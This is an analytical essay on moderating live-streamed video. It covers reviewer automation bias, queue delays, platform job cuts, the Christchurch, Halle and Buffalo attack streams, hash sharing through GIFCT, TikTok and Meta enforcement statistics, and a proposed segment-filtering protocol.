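When alerts are usually right, reviewers may start to accept them without checking, which is called automation bias. Deodhar and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. They set the software so that at least 40% of its hints would be correct, and reviewers accepted 35%. Of the violations that reviewers marked, 56% did not overlap with any hint, so reviewers were also looking beyond the places the software suggested.

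The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers accepted the right hints. Suppose 40 of 100 hints are correct. Reviewers who accept 35 could have chosen 35 correct ones, or 20 correct ones and 15 wrong ones. The comparison with expert decisions is stronger evidence, because precision and recall both improved, which would be unlikely if reviewers had simply followed bad hints. But people using a tool that is right 40% of the time get constant practice in disagreeing with it. This study can't show how carefully they would check a tool that is right 95% of the time, where they would get very little of that practice.

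Tang and colleagues also noticed that when the software had wrongly flagged a harmless video, volunteers using the new tool took longer to review it than those using the ordinary screen, apparently because they were working out whether the software was right. The two groups were about equally accurate. This suggests that the tool's users did not blindly trust the flag, although the finding comes from a single video and the volunteers knew they were taking part in a test. In a live queue, the extra seconds would also delay every alert waiting behind that video.

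More precise alerts would reduce fatigue, but they could make the job more distressing. A reviewer handling 100 alerts an hour sees about two real violations at the lenient threshold, but would see about 37 at the strict threshold, where 60 of 160 flags are real. The whole team would see fewer violations, because the strict threshold misses some that the lenient one catches. But if the company cut the team in proportion to the drop in alerts, each remaining reviewer would spend far more of the day watching violence or self-harm.

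Blurring the picture or muting the sound may reduce the shock, but it can also hide details the reviewer needs to make a decision. Regular breaks and time with a counsellor take reviewers away from the queue, so a platform has to hire enough people to cover them. Ouazar told LBC that TikTok had described training its AI as a way to shield moderators from the worst material. She also alleged that its London moderators lacked psychiatric support, and LBC reports no reply from TikTok on that point.

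### Languages, nights and TikTok's job cuts

A reviewer who doesn't speak the broadcaster's language may miss a threat or a call for help. Automatic transcripts only partly solve this, because they are much less accurate in some languages than in others. Platforms therefore need reviewers for each language, but splitting a team into small language groups makes alerts wait longer, even if each person's workload stays the same.

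| Team on duty | Alerts an hour | Alerts per reviewer | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reviewer | 100 | 100 | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| 3 reviewers | 300 | 100 | 42 seconds |
| 12 reviewers | 1,200 | 100 | 7 seconds |

The calculation again uses Erlang C, with 30 seconds per review. In the large team, someone is likely to be free when an alert arrives. A lone reviewer on a night shift may be busy with another stream, and nobody checks the queue while that reviewer is on a break. Platforms can pass alerts to a team in another time zone if it includes people who speak the stream's language. They can also let any reviewer handle alerts that depend only on the picture, and save the language specialists for the rest.

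TikTok has been reducing its moderation staff. About 400 moderators in London lost their jobs in December 2025, and the company later cut 300 trust and safety jobs in Ireland, according to LBC. Hutchinson (2026) reported another round of cuts in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* on 6 August 2026, two days after the Hilton broadcast. These cuts take effect on 5 October. LBC describes all 250 people in Nashville as content moderators, while Hutchinson says only that the closure affects moderation staff.

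Ouazar says TikTok's human teams worked around the clock when she was there. She alleges that the London cuts followed attempts to form a union, and her legal action against the company includes a union-busting claim. The chair of the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee accused TikTok of providing no evidence that the cuts made moderation more effective, and said the cuts put users' lives at risk.

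TikTok defended the cuts in 2025. Law, the policy director, said the company was making the changes gradually and with human oversight so that it could respond if results fell short. TikTok also said it had set a "very high benchmark" for safety, and that software alone found and removed 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules.

The 85% figure covers only what TikTok removed, so it doesn't measure how much it missed. It also covers all content, most of which is probably not live. Automation may leave the hardest decisions to people, since software can remove the clearest violations by itself. Waits need not grow much if automation reduces the number of alerts as quickly as TikTok reduces its staff, but they can grow sharply if alerts fall more slowly. In the queue example, with 300 alerts an hour, going from four reviewers to three raises the mean wait from 6 seconds to 42,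 and two reviewers could not keep up.

None of this shows that the job cuts delayed the removal of Hilton's stream. TikTok sent the stream to a US team, so the cuts in London and Ireland may not have affected its removal, and the Nashville cuts had not yet taken effect.

### When a reviewer really decides

A platform can truthfully say that a person reviews every alert even if that person has almost no influence on the result. The moderators in the study by Tang and colleagues each reviewed more than 10,000 short clips a day, which allows less than three seconds per clip in an eight-hour shift. That may be enough time to recognise a banned product, but it isn't enough to tell a sparring session from an assault, so the reviewer would have to rely on the software's judgement or guess.

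Time targets also affect decisions. Google's expert reviewers, unlike its generalists, had no fixed productivity targets, and Deodhar and colleagues say this let them review videos more thoroughly. A platform that wants reviewers to question the software has to count a careful rejection as useful work, even if it takes twice as long as an approval.

A platform can detect a problem from the share of alerts its reviewers confirm. Suppose it knows from careful checks that 40% of its alerts are correct, but its reviewers end 95 of every 100 flagged streams. At least 55 of those streams were harmless, so the reviewers are mostly accepting the system's score. A confirmation rate near 40% would be more reassuring, but reviewers could still be ending the wrong streams.

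The platform could get a clearer answer from an experiment that hides the score from half of its reviewers and includes streams that the software scored badly wrong. If both groups make the same decisions, reviewers are probably judging the video for themselves. If those who see the score repeat the software's mistakes more often, the platform could ask reviewers for an initial decision before showing them the score. Deodhar and colleagues suggest two other remedies: making reviewers watch at least some of the flagged segments and showing them how confident the model is. Showing the confidence could backfire if the model is often confidently wrong.

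A reviewer's control also depends on what happens when nobody responds to an alert. If only a reviewer can end the stream, viewers may keep watching an assault while the alert waits in a long queue. If the software ends the stream after two minutes unless a reviewer objects, the reviewer can only veto the removal, and loses that chance if the alert waits any longer. In the 345-alert example, 56% of alerts waited more than two minutes. A timer would shorten that queue by removing streams from it, but would still end some of them before a reviewer had seen them.

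## What did live-streamed attacks show about detection?

TikTok's software flagged the self-harm broadcast of August 2026 within minutes, and the delay came after the alert. Facebook's software raised no alert on 15 March 2019, when a gunman streamed part of an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which he killed 51 people. In Buffalo, New York, in 2022, Twitch ended an attacker's stream less than two minutes after the violence began, but millions of people later saw the footage. A platform can fail to detect an attack, act too slowly on an alert or fail to stop copies, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

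### Christchurch

Facebook published two accounts of the broadcast within days. In *Update on New Zealand*, its deputy general counsel, Sonderby (2019), wrote that the first user report came 29 minutes after the video started and 12 minutes after the live broadcast ended. The broadcast therefore lasted 17 minutes. The video had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 by the time Facebook removed it, so at least 95% of those views came after the broadcast.

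Facebook never interrupted the stream. It took down the recording within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand Police. Neither account gives the time of that contact, so we don't know how long the recording stayed up after the first user report. Before anyone alerted the company, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

Review procedures may have added to the delay. Rosen said that in 2018 Facebook extended the priority it gave live videos to those that had ended within the past few hours, but only when someone reported them for suicide. The people who first reported the Christchurch video gave other reasons, so Facebook handled their reports under different procedures. The broadcast was already over, so faster handling could not have shortened it, but might have reduced the number of people who watched the recording.

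The lack of reports during the broadcast shows that a platform cannot rely much on a small audience to report an attack. Suppose each viewer independently has a 1% chance of reporting an attack while it is live. The chance of at least one report is then 87% with 200 viewers, 25% with 28 and 5% with five. The later attacks in Buffalo and in Halle, Germany, had live audiences of about 28 and five respectively. The chance could be even lower if the attacker has invited sympathisers to watch.

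### Too few examples to learn from

Rosen gave two reasons why software had not caught the video, one of which was a shortage of training data. He wrote that a classifier needs many thousands of examples, and that Facebook had enough for nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence, but not for "this specific kind of content", because such attacks are rare.

Facebook made a similar argument to British MPs that April, at a hearing on hate crime (Fortune, 2019). Testifying for the company, Neil Potts said that the live format, the first-person view and the many copies shared by the media had made the video unusual, according to the UK Parliament's transcript. The committee's chair objected that Facebook had had problems with live streams before. Potts agreed but said events like Christchurch were very rare.

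A former Twitch employee described the same shortage that Facebook did, saying there was plenty of pornography to train systems on but very little footage like the Buffalo shooting (Grayson, 2022, *How Twitch took down Buffalo shooter’s stream in under 2 minutes*).

An internal Facebook review from June 2019 also supports Rosen's explanation. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* reports that, according to the review, the stream scored relatively low on the company's classifier for graphic violence. The classifier, trained on other kinds of violent video, had apparently not learned to recognise this one. Because the score was low, a slightly lower threshold would probably not have helped.

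The shortage of data does not fully excuse Facebook. By 27 June, 104 days after the attack, its task force had described how to get more from police and body-camera footage, military videos, and recordings of recreational shooting and simulations. Facebook obtained material through partnerships with law enforcement. People had been streaming violence on Facebook Live since 2016, so the company could have started collecting these substitutes earlier.

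Because live-streamed attacks are rare, detectors are also hard to test. If a company's software caught all ten real attacks in a set of recordings not used in training, the 95% confidence interval for recall would still run from 69% to 100%. Staged footage can provide more test cases, but a detector that does well on it may do worse on a real attack, where the light, sound and camera movement may all differ.

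The need for thousands of examples may be less of an obstacle for newer general-purpose models, which can apply a written description of a violation without separate training. But the tests by Yew and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues did not measure detection of live attacks separately, so they don't show whether this is true for such attacks.

### Would video games have swamped the reviewers?

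Rosen also warned that if the software flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, reviewers could miss a real attack. This explains why Facebook was wary of making the software more sensitive. In the Christchurch case, the software produced no alert, so reviewers did not overlook one.

The workload of reviewing false alerts looks manageable. Suppose the software wrongly flagged 3,000 game streams a day and each review took 30 seconds. Reviewers would spend 25 hours a day on them, or about three shifts. Ten times as many false alerts would take about 30 shifts. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers at the time.

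Alert fatigue would be a bigger problem. At 3,000 false alerts a day, reviewers would dismiss more than a million a year, perhaps without seeing a real attack. A separate team for these alerts could at least have kept the fatigue from affecting review of the rest of the queue.

Rosen's concern is a much more convincing argument against ending streams automatically. Software that ended every flagged stream would cut off 3,000 harmless broadcasts a day to stop perhaps one attack a year.

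Games are an even bigger problem for Twitch because they make up much of its programming. The former employee quoted by Grayson said software had to check whether a scene looked like violence, whether it looked like a known game, and whether it looked like violence in a game. Games keep getting more realistic, and the software has very little time to classify a scene.

Software can also mistake a real attack for something harmless. Internal Facebook documents described in Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) show that the company's software labelled some attackers' live streams as paintball games or a trip through a car wash. A model trained to filter out anything resembling a game will send reviewers fewer false alerts, but it may also filter out a real attack that resembles one.

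### What Facebook changed, and what the leaked documents showed

Facebook trained a detector for first-person shootings on the footage it had collected and improved another tool, called XrayOC. According to the June 2019 review, as reported by Gizmodo, the company's systems could previously detect violent content that broke its rules only after five minutes of broadcast. With the changes, they could flag footage from a live-streamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

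Twelve seconds is 25 times as fast as five minutes, but the old delay cannot by itself explain the failure in Christchurch. The stream ran for 17 minutes, so the system had about 12 minutes left to flag it after the first five. The low score was a more serious problem, so it mattered more whether the new detector would score such a stream highly. Gizmodo gives neither a recall nor a false-positive rate for the detector, so we know how quickly it could flag a shooting but not how many shootings it would miss.

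The 12 seconds also leave out the wait for a reviewer, which in a busy queue can be far longer than the detection itself.

Facebook also reduced the process for reporting violence or terrorism to one click, added an internal terrorism tag so that staff could track the reported videos, and restricted who could go live. It was spending $7.5 million on research into detecting manipulated media because edited copies had been hard to find, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook is cracking down on live streaming* (2019).

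In November 2019, MIT Technology Review's *This is how Facebook's AI looks for bad stuff* judged that Facebook would have a better chance of catching a similar attack. But documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 showed that Facebook's AI still couldn't consistently identify first-person shooting videos, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*.

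The documents also contain a March 2021 estimate of how much violating material Facebook's automated systems removed. Ars Technica reports that the removed posts accounted for 0.6% of views of violence and incitement, while Fox Business gives the figure as 0.6% of all violating content of this type. To make such estimates, Facebook ran its tools on a sample of posts and had moderators check the results. Either way, the figure covers ordinary posts and threats as well as live video, so it isn't the recall of the shooting detector. It also leaves out posts that Facebook showed to fewer people but did not remove.

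Automated systems removed so little partly because of concern about false alarms. Company insiders said that Facebook's leaders worried more about removing too many posts than too few, and that engineers were therefore more likely to train models to avoid false positives. In the company's surveys, users around the world ranked mistaken removals lowest among their concerns. People who have never lost a post or a stream to a mistake may underrate the harm, but the surveys suggest that Facebook gave false positives more weight than many of its users would have.

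Gizmodo lists three broadcasts that the improved systems failed to stop in 2020 and 2021. Two were shootings that the software did not flag. The third was a bomb threat that a man streamed for hours in August 2021. A Facebook spokesperson said the company was in contact with the police at the time and removed the man's videos and profile. Facebook may have known about the stream for some time before removing it, so the stream's length is weak evidence about detection.

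### Halle and Buffalo

Less than seven months after Christchurch, a gunman used Twitch to stream an attack outside a synagogue in Halle. About five people watched live, and a recording had more than 2,000 views in about 30 minutes before Twitch removed it, according to Fortune (2019). Fortune and Grayson both report that it took 35 minutes to bring down the original stream. But Twitch may not have interrupted the stream, because Grayson describes the recording as automatically generated, and Twitch would probably have removed the recording at once if it had identified the attack and ended the broadcast.

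On 14 May 2022, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a predominantly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) draws on a briefing from Twitch and more than 20 meetings with companies, researchers and officials. New York's attorney general published a separate investigation in October 2022.

According to The Root, the attorney general found that the Buffalo stream lasted 24 minutes and mostly showed the drive to the supermarket. The two-minute figure in Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022) covers only the shooting. A detector that looked for violence could not have found any in the first 22 minutes, however good it was.

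Grayson reports 22 concurrent viewers, while Ofcom gives a maximum of 28, based on the number of times someone started the video. Both figures could be correct if a few people left before others arrived.

It is not clear who or what alerted Twitch to the Buffalo stream. Twitch told Ofcom that it combined automatic detection, user reports and round-the-clock review, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) noted that the company had not said how it learned of this stream. Megan Squire, a technology expert at the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, told the newspaper that a viewer had probably flagged it. If she is right, user reporting and quick review worked in Buffalo, but the case does not show whether software could recognise the attack.

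A person probably made the final decision in either case. A week before the attack, Rob Lewington, who ran Twitch's safety operations, told Grayson that the company kept a human involved in every decision. If it did so here, the Buffalo response shows that human approval doesn't have to add many minutes, at least when the platform treats the alarm as urgent.

The table compares these three attacks with the TikTok self-harm broadcast, where software did raise an alert.

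| Broadcast | Time live | First alarm | Time to interruption | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, Facebook, 2019 | 17 minutes | None while live; first user report at minute 29 | No interruption; removal of the recording after police contact | About 1.5 million uploads removed or blocked on Facebook in 24 hours |
| Halle, Twitch, 2019 | 35 minutes | Unclear | 35 minutes, if Twitch ended it | About 2,200 views of Twitch's own recording |
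| Buffalo, Twitch, 2022 | 24 minutes | Not disclosed; probably a viewer, in Squire's opinion | Under 2 minutes from the start of the violence | Millions of views across several platforms |
| Self-harm broadcast, TikTok, 2026 | About 15 minutes | Software, within minutes | About 15 minutes from the start of the stream | Hundreds of versions on TikTok three weeks later |

The attorney general argued in her report that even Twitch's response in Buffalo was too slow: "Two minutes is still too much" (quoted in Next TV's *N.Y. Governor, Attorney General Seek New Social Media Restrictions*). A faster cut would have been better for the people watching live and left less footage to copy, but even a 12-second clip can spread if one viewer records it.

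### How platforms recognise copies

Hash matching could not detect the live Christchurch broadcast because there was no earlier recording to match it against. Facebook then hashed the original recording so that its systems could automatically remove visually similar uploads.

An exact hash changes if someone alters a file even slightly, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two pictures look alike. Suppose the software reduces each sampled frame to a string of 64 ones and zeros. To check a new upload, it compares each frame's string with the stored strings and counts the positions that differ. A slightly blurred copy might differ in five positions, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 on average. If the platform accepts up to eight differences as a match, it will catch the blurred copy. A higher limit would catch more heavily altered copies but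 also produce more false matches.

In the first 24 hours after the Christchurch attack, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the attack video at upload and removed about 300,000 after they were posted. Sonderby's total of 1.5 million includes both figures, but Ofcom mistakenly presents the 1.2 million as additional to that total.

Of the copies it found, Facebook blocked about 80% before anyone could see them on the platform. This figure leaves out copies that Facebook never found, so it isn't a true recall figure. Even a high success rate wouldn't have been enough, because there were so many attempts. Blocking 99% of 1.5 million uploads would still have let 15,000 through.

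Rosen and Good Morning America both said that matching had worked well against propaganda from groups such as Islamic State. The Christchurch video was harder to match because so many people made their own versions. Some changed the video to avoid detection, but others filmed a television or recorded their screens, and websites re-cut the footage for their readers. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants. It added experimental audio matching to find copies that looked different but had the same soundtrack.

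Facebook also banned every version of the video, including copies shared to raise awareness and short clips in news reports. Rosen acknowledged that people had shared the video to condemn the violence, so the ban prevented some legitimate uses. But it also meant that the software didn't need to work out why someone had posted a copy. Automatic removal is easier to justify here than on a new live stream, because a person has already judged the original and the rule makes no exceptions.

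### Copies on other platforms

A platform's own hashes cannot stop copies on other platforms, so companies share them through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. After Christchurch, members shared more than 800 distinct videos. GIFCT later adopted an emergency procedure for live-streamed killings, in which it alerts all members, who add hashes of the footage to a shared database.

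GIFCT activated the procedure about two hours after the Buffalo attack and kept it running for 25.5 hours. Ofcom reports that members added about 870 distinct items to the database in that time, 740 of them images and 130 videos. Some experts it interviewed believed that the database and the procedure had greatly reduced the spread of terrorist material on members' platforms since Christchurch. According to Next TV, the attorney general found that many large platforms had responded faster to the Buffalo material than to material from earlier attacks, but she criticised their policies as inconsistent and opaque.

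Much of the Buffalo footage reached large platforms through links to copies on smaller ones. Grayson reports that one link to the video-hosting site Streamable was shared 46,000 times on Facebook and stayed up for more than ten hours. Facebook told Ofcom that most of what spread on Facebook and Instagram was links rather than the footage itself. Platforms cannot use video hashes to recognise web addresses, and many of the smaller sites couldn't use GIFCT's hash database because they weren't members.

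Rosen wrote in March 2019 that GIFCT members were experimenting with sharing links systematically. More than three years later, Ofcom found that GIFCT still did not hash links, though it was working on adding a database of them from Tech Against Terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist material, identified 105 unique copies of the Buffalo stream and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms within five days.

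Copies of the videos harmed people who had not searched for them. New Zealand officials told Ofcom that people had sent victims of the Christchurch attack videos of both attacks, along with hateful messages. Platforms often do not scan private messages, so a hash database may not stop copies sent that way.

Copies also spread much more after some attacks than others. In September 2022 a man streamed part of a series of shootings in Memphis, Tennessee, on Facebook Live. GIFCT activated the same procedure as it had for Buffalo, but the footage spread much less. Ofcom concluded that companies' responses seemed to have had very little influence on its spread, and that ideology and a small group of committed supporters could make a large difference.

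The contrast between Buffalo and Memphis is good evidence that demand for the footage affects how far it spreads. It is weaker evidence that the companies' response had no effect, because GIFCT used its procedure in both cases. Judging the procedure's effect would require knowing how far the Buffalo video would have spread without it.

Sharing hashes also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly adds a news report or a harmless clip to the shared database, other members may remove it too, possibly without anyone reviewing it again. For this reason, Ofcom recommends regular audits and published error rates.

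## When do platforms let software act on a live stream without a reviewer?

Platforms are most willing to let software act alone when a violation is easy to recognise or a mistake would do little harm. Warnings, blurring and other steps that leave the stream running attract interest largely for the second reason. Copies of a known attack video show content that someone has already judged, while a new live stream does not, yet TikTok now suspends more than half a million streams a day.

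### TikTok's LIVE suspensions

TikTok suspended 32.2 million sessions on TikTok LIVE, its streaming service, in the third quarter of 2025 and 42.8 million in the fourth, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026). The total rose to 50.8 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 564,000 a day, according to Identity Magazine's *TikTok Strengthens Platform Safety Across MENA* (2026).

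TikTok separately counts sessions in which it warned the broadcaster or withheld earnings under its rules on making money from streams. It first released this count with its figures for the second quarter of 2025, according to HapaKenya's *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement* (2025). The table also draws on a TikTok press release carried by Zawya and on allAfrica's *Kenya*, which covers the second quarter of 2026. A dash means that none of these sources gives the global figure.

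| Quarter | Sessions suspended | Sessions with a warning or loss of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | More than 36.7 million | 2.3 million |
| Third, 2025 | 32.2 million | – |
| Fourth, 2025 | 42.8 million | 17.7 million |
| First, 2026 | 50.8 million | 58.2 million |
| Second, 2026 | – | 47.2 million |

The 2026 figures may not be fully comparable with those for 2025. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* that a separate management group took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026 and now publishes its own enforcement reports. It is unclear whether the "global" totals still include the United States. If they don't, the 18.6% rise between the last two suspension figures understates growth elsewhere.

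Even numbers this large don't prove that software is making all the decisions. At 30 seconds each, reviewers could approve 564,000 suspensions in about 4,700 hours, or 590 eight-hour shifts. If only 40% of alerts led to a suspension, reviewing them all would take about 1,470 shifts a day. That would be expensive, but possible for a company with thousands of safety staff.

TikTok reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations. Its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), submitted to the state's attorney general, gives nudity and youth safety as examples and says that software passes less certain cases to a reviewer. TikTok also said that its technology was handling more shocking and graphic videos, which it gave as the reason that the number removed by moderators fell by 60% over 2024.

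That account covers all content, and the global LIVE totals don't show how many suspensions a reviewer approved. TikTok's EU reports are a better source for this split, because the company added measures of automated LIVE enforcement to them in 2025 (TikTok's *Digital Services Act*, 2025). TikTok attributed 97.4% of removals in the second quarter of 2026 to automation, but this more widely quoted figure applies only to videos. TikTok calls enforcement "proactive" when it acts before any user reports the content, and a reviewer may still have made the decision.

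Figures from four countries suggest that TikTok may have started interrupting streams for less serious violations. In Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates, it interrupted about 975,000 streams in the last quarter of 2025, according to Arab News, and 2.3 million in the next quarter, according to Identity Magazine. Over the same period, the number of broadcasters it banned in those countries rose by only 10%, from about 358,000 to 394,000. If people had just streamed more, bans would probably have risen faster. The difference could mean that TikTok lowered its threshold for interrupting streams, which would also cut off more harmless ones, or that it became more reluctant to ban people.

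### Why restored sessions don't give an error rate

TikTok restored 3.75 million LIVE sessions in the fourth quarter of 2025. That number is equal to 8.8% of the 42.8 million suspensions, but the percentage isn't an error rate.

The restored sessions may not have been suspended ones. Arab News mentions them in the same sentence as the 17.7 million sessions with a warning or loss of earnings. If they all came from that group, TikTok reversed 21% of those actions, but if some were suspended sessions, it reversed 6.2% of the combined total. Some restorations may also have reversed decisions from the previous quarter.

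Even with the right denominator, the share of decisions a platform reverses depends heavily on who appeals. The table compares two imaginary platforms that each suspend 1,000 streams.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions | 200 | 60 |
| Broadcasters who appeal them | 60 | 54 |
| Appeals that succeed | 54 | 54 |
| Restored, as a share of suspensions | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| True error rate | 20% | 6% |

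Many broadcasters may not bother to appeal after a live stream, because a successful appeal won't bring back the audience. Others may never learn how to appeal, or may accept a wrong decision. A platform could therefore lower its restoration rate by making appeals harder, without making its software more accurate. A reviewer may also wrongly restore a stream that did break the rules.

In a company response published in April 2026, TikTok (2026) cited the share of removed videos that it later restored as evidence of how accurate its moderation is. That share was under 5% for the last quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok restored 8.8 million of 184 million videos, or 4.8%, according to IT-Online. The 8.8% for LIVE is almost twice as high, but the difference may reflect how often people appeal against each kind of decision rather than how often TikTok makes mistakes.

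The European Commission reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed under the Digital Services Act. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. If users appealed one decision in ten, the reversals would amount to 3% of all decisions.

To estimate the error rate properly, a platform would have to randomly sample suspended streams, including those nobody appealed, and have independent reviewers judge the recordings. Software often acts on a short passage, so the platform would need to keep that part of the video.

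### What TikTok's EU accuracy figures cover

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025 and took action on 93.8% of violating content without human review. Social Media Today quotes the company saying that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". If both percentages apply to the full 112 million, software made about 105 million decisions, and the 2.4% that TikTok did not confirm would be about 2.5 million mistakes.

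That estimate assumes that every decision TikTok did not confirm was wrong. It also depends on what TikTok counted as confirmation. Checks on a random sample would be good evidence, but treating every unappealed decision as correct would hide many errors. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* mentions "subsequent checks" but doesn't describe them.

The figure is also a poor guide to live video, because the 112 million items include uploaded videos, advertisements, product listings and comments as well as live streams. Suppose 5 million of the 105 million automated decisions concerned live streams, and 10% of those were wrong. If 2% of the other 100 million were wrong, there would again be 2.5 million mistakes in total, and the overall accuracy would still be about 97.6%. Readers could not tell from the published average that the software was wrong five times as often on live streams as on everything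 else.

Changes in what TikTok counts also make comparisons over time difficult. For the first half of 2025, TikTok reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2%. If that percentage applied to every removal, there were about 220,000 mistakes, less than a tenth of the estimate for the following six months. But the later report was the first to include comments, which may explain much of the increase.

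TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

### Meta's move from reviewers to AI

Meta announced wider use of AI in moderation in March 2026 and has also cut human moderation jobs, including contract work. It told the Guardian in November that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than people when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

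Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account, saying the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. Some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and one employee described looking for particular teams and finding that they no longer existed. Staff also said users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

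Both accounts could be accurate, because an average can improve while some groups of users get worse decisions. For example, human reviewers might make 100 mistakes in a test, 80 on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages. If AI made 60 mistakes on the same English posts and 27 on the others, total mistakes would fall by 13%, to 87, but mistakes in languages other than English would rise by 35%. Meta's statement did not include separate results for each language or the number of mistakes the human reviewers had made.

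The employees' evidence is also limited, because they can see individual failures and the effects of job cuts but may not know the overall error rate. They have an interest in defending human review, just as Meta has an interest in showing that its investment in AI worked.

Neither Meta's statement nor the objections mention live video. A test on finished posts would not show how long the software takes to recognise a violation that is still developing, or how often it ends a stream too early. Instagram's December 2023 announcement about deleting live nudity is still better evidence for automatic action on Meta's live video. Meta's general move towards AI makes further automation of live video moderation plausible, but the 13% and 10% figures don't measure how well it would work.

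Twitch appears to have kept people more involved. Freeman (2025), in *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ*, attributes Twitch's heavy reliance on human moderators to the computing needed to analyse so many streams in real time. In 2022, Twitch's head of safety operations likewise spoke of keeping a person in every decision, although the company may have changed its practice since. Comparable information about YouTube and Kick, another streaming service, is hard to find, so TikTok's figures are weak evidence of how much of the industry lets software end streams.

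### Warnings, lost earnings and smaller audiences

TikTok issued a warning or withheld earnings in 2.3 million LIVE sessions in the second quarter of 2025 and in 58.2 million in the first quarter of 2026. Rule-breaking is unlikely to have grown 25-fold in nine months, so most of the increase probably came from TikTok enforcing its rules more widely.

TikTok says warnings teach broadcasters the rules and give them a chance to change their behavior. The next quarter's figures offer some support for this. The number of broadcasters affected rose from about 22 million to 26.8 million, but the number of affected sessions fell to 47.2 million, so the average per affected broadcaster fell from 2.6 to 1.8. Perhaps people stopped breaking the rules after a warning, but the average would also fall if TikTok had reached many occasional streamers for the first time.

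Warnings and financial penalties are easier to automate than stream interruptions because the platform can undo them without the broadcaster losing the audience. But they don't stop viewers from seeing an assault. TikTok combines warnings and penalties in its totals, so it is unclear how many broadcasters lost money and how many only saw a message.

Platforms can also stop recommending a stream. TikTok makes some content ineligible for its For You feed, which recommends videos to a broad audience. This includes nudity, dangerous activities, shocking and graphic content, and LIVE streams whose main purpose is to send people to another service. TikTok notifies the people affected and lets them appeal.

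A platform could also remove a suspect stream from its recommendation feed while an alert waits for a reviewer. If 100 people are watching the stream and recommendations bring in another 50 every minute, 300 people will have seen some of it after four minutes. Removing it from the feed at once would keep the number at 100. If the alert turned out to be false, the broadcaster would have missed 200 potential viewers but kept the existing audience. Removal from the feed wouldn't help the 100 people already watching, and it would achieve little on a stream that gets most of its viewers from links.

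Blurring can protect people who are already watching a stream. The platform can blur the picture on its own servers or instruct the viewer's app to do so. If adults can tap to remove the blur, a false alarm interrupts them briefly but doesn't stop them from watching the broadcast. TikTok lists "opt-in" screens, which people have to accept before viewing, among its protections. But for a suspected assault, the platform may want to keep the blur in place until a reviewer has looked, because some people would remove it out of curiosity.

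Sending private video calls to reviewers would invade the callers' privacy. Instead, software on the phone can analyse the picture, pause the call if it detects nudity, and ask the user whether to continue. The user can correct a false alarm in a few seconds, and no outsider sees the call. The same design would be much weaker on a public stream if the broadcaster could override it, because someone who intended to break the rules would choose to continue.

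### Dropping a segment instead of the stream

Freeman proposes removing only the parts of a live stream that break a rule. His design extends Media over QUIC (MoQ), a protocol still in development for sending live video. It divides a stream into short segments, each containing a group of frames that a device can decode without the rest of the video.

The broadcaster sends each segment to a relay server, which forwards it first to one or more "analysers". These can be other servers or viewers' devices. An analyser checks the segment for a particular category, such as flashing lights or smoking, and sends back an approval if it finds nothing. Viewers who have switched on a filter for that category receive the segment only after the approval. If the relay receives an approval for a later segment but not for an earlier one, it treats the earlier one as rejected and skips to the next approved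 segment.

Viewers without a filter get the video straight away, so the same stream can have several versions. For example, a platform could show scenes with alcohol to adults but withhold them from children.

Freeman gives a formula for the longest delay that a viewer with a filter should experience:

longest delay = p + A + F + V + G

Here p is the time a segment takes to travel from the broadcaster to the relay, A is the time from the relay to the slowest analyser, and F is the time for the slowest approval to return. V is the time from the relay to the viewer, and G is the length of the longest segment. If p and V are 50 milliseconds each, A and F are 40 milliseconds each, and segments last one second, the delay is 1.18 seconds. Without a filter it would be about 0.1 seconds. The analysis has to take less time than the segment lasts, or segments pile up and the delay keeps growing.

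Freeman tested the system with a simple detector for strobe lights, which can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. The detector compared the brightness of sampled pixels in consecutive frames and rejected a segment if it found at least two large changes close together. A webcam sent one-second segments to two viewers on the same computer, one acting as the analyser and the other using the filter. The filtered video arrived between 0.994 and 1.005 seconds later than the unfiltered video. When Freeman added a flashing light, the filtered video appeared to pause until the flashing stopped.

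The test shows that the mechanism works, at least on one machine, but strobes are unusually easy to detect because the evidence fits within a second and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. To judge a fight, software may need to see the previous 20 seconds. Checking all 20 seconds before releasing any of the video would delay the stream by at least that long. If the software checked shorter segments, viewers would see the start of the fight before the software recognised it.

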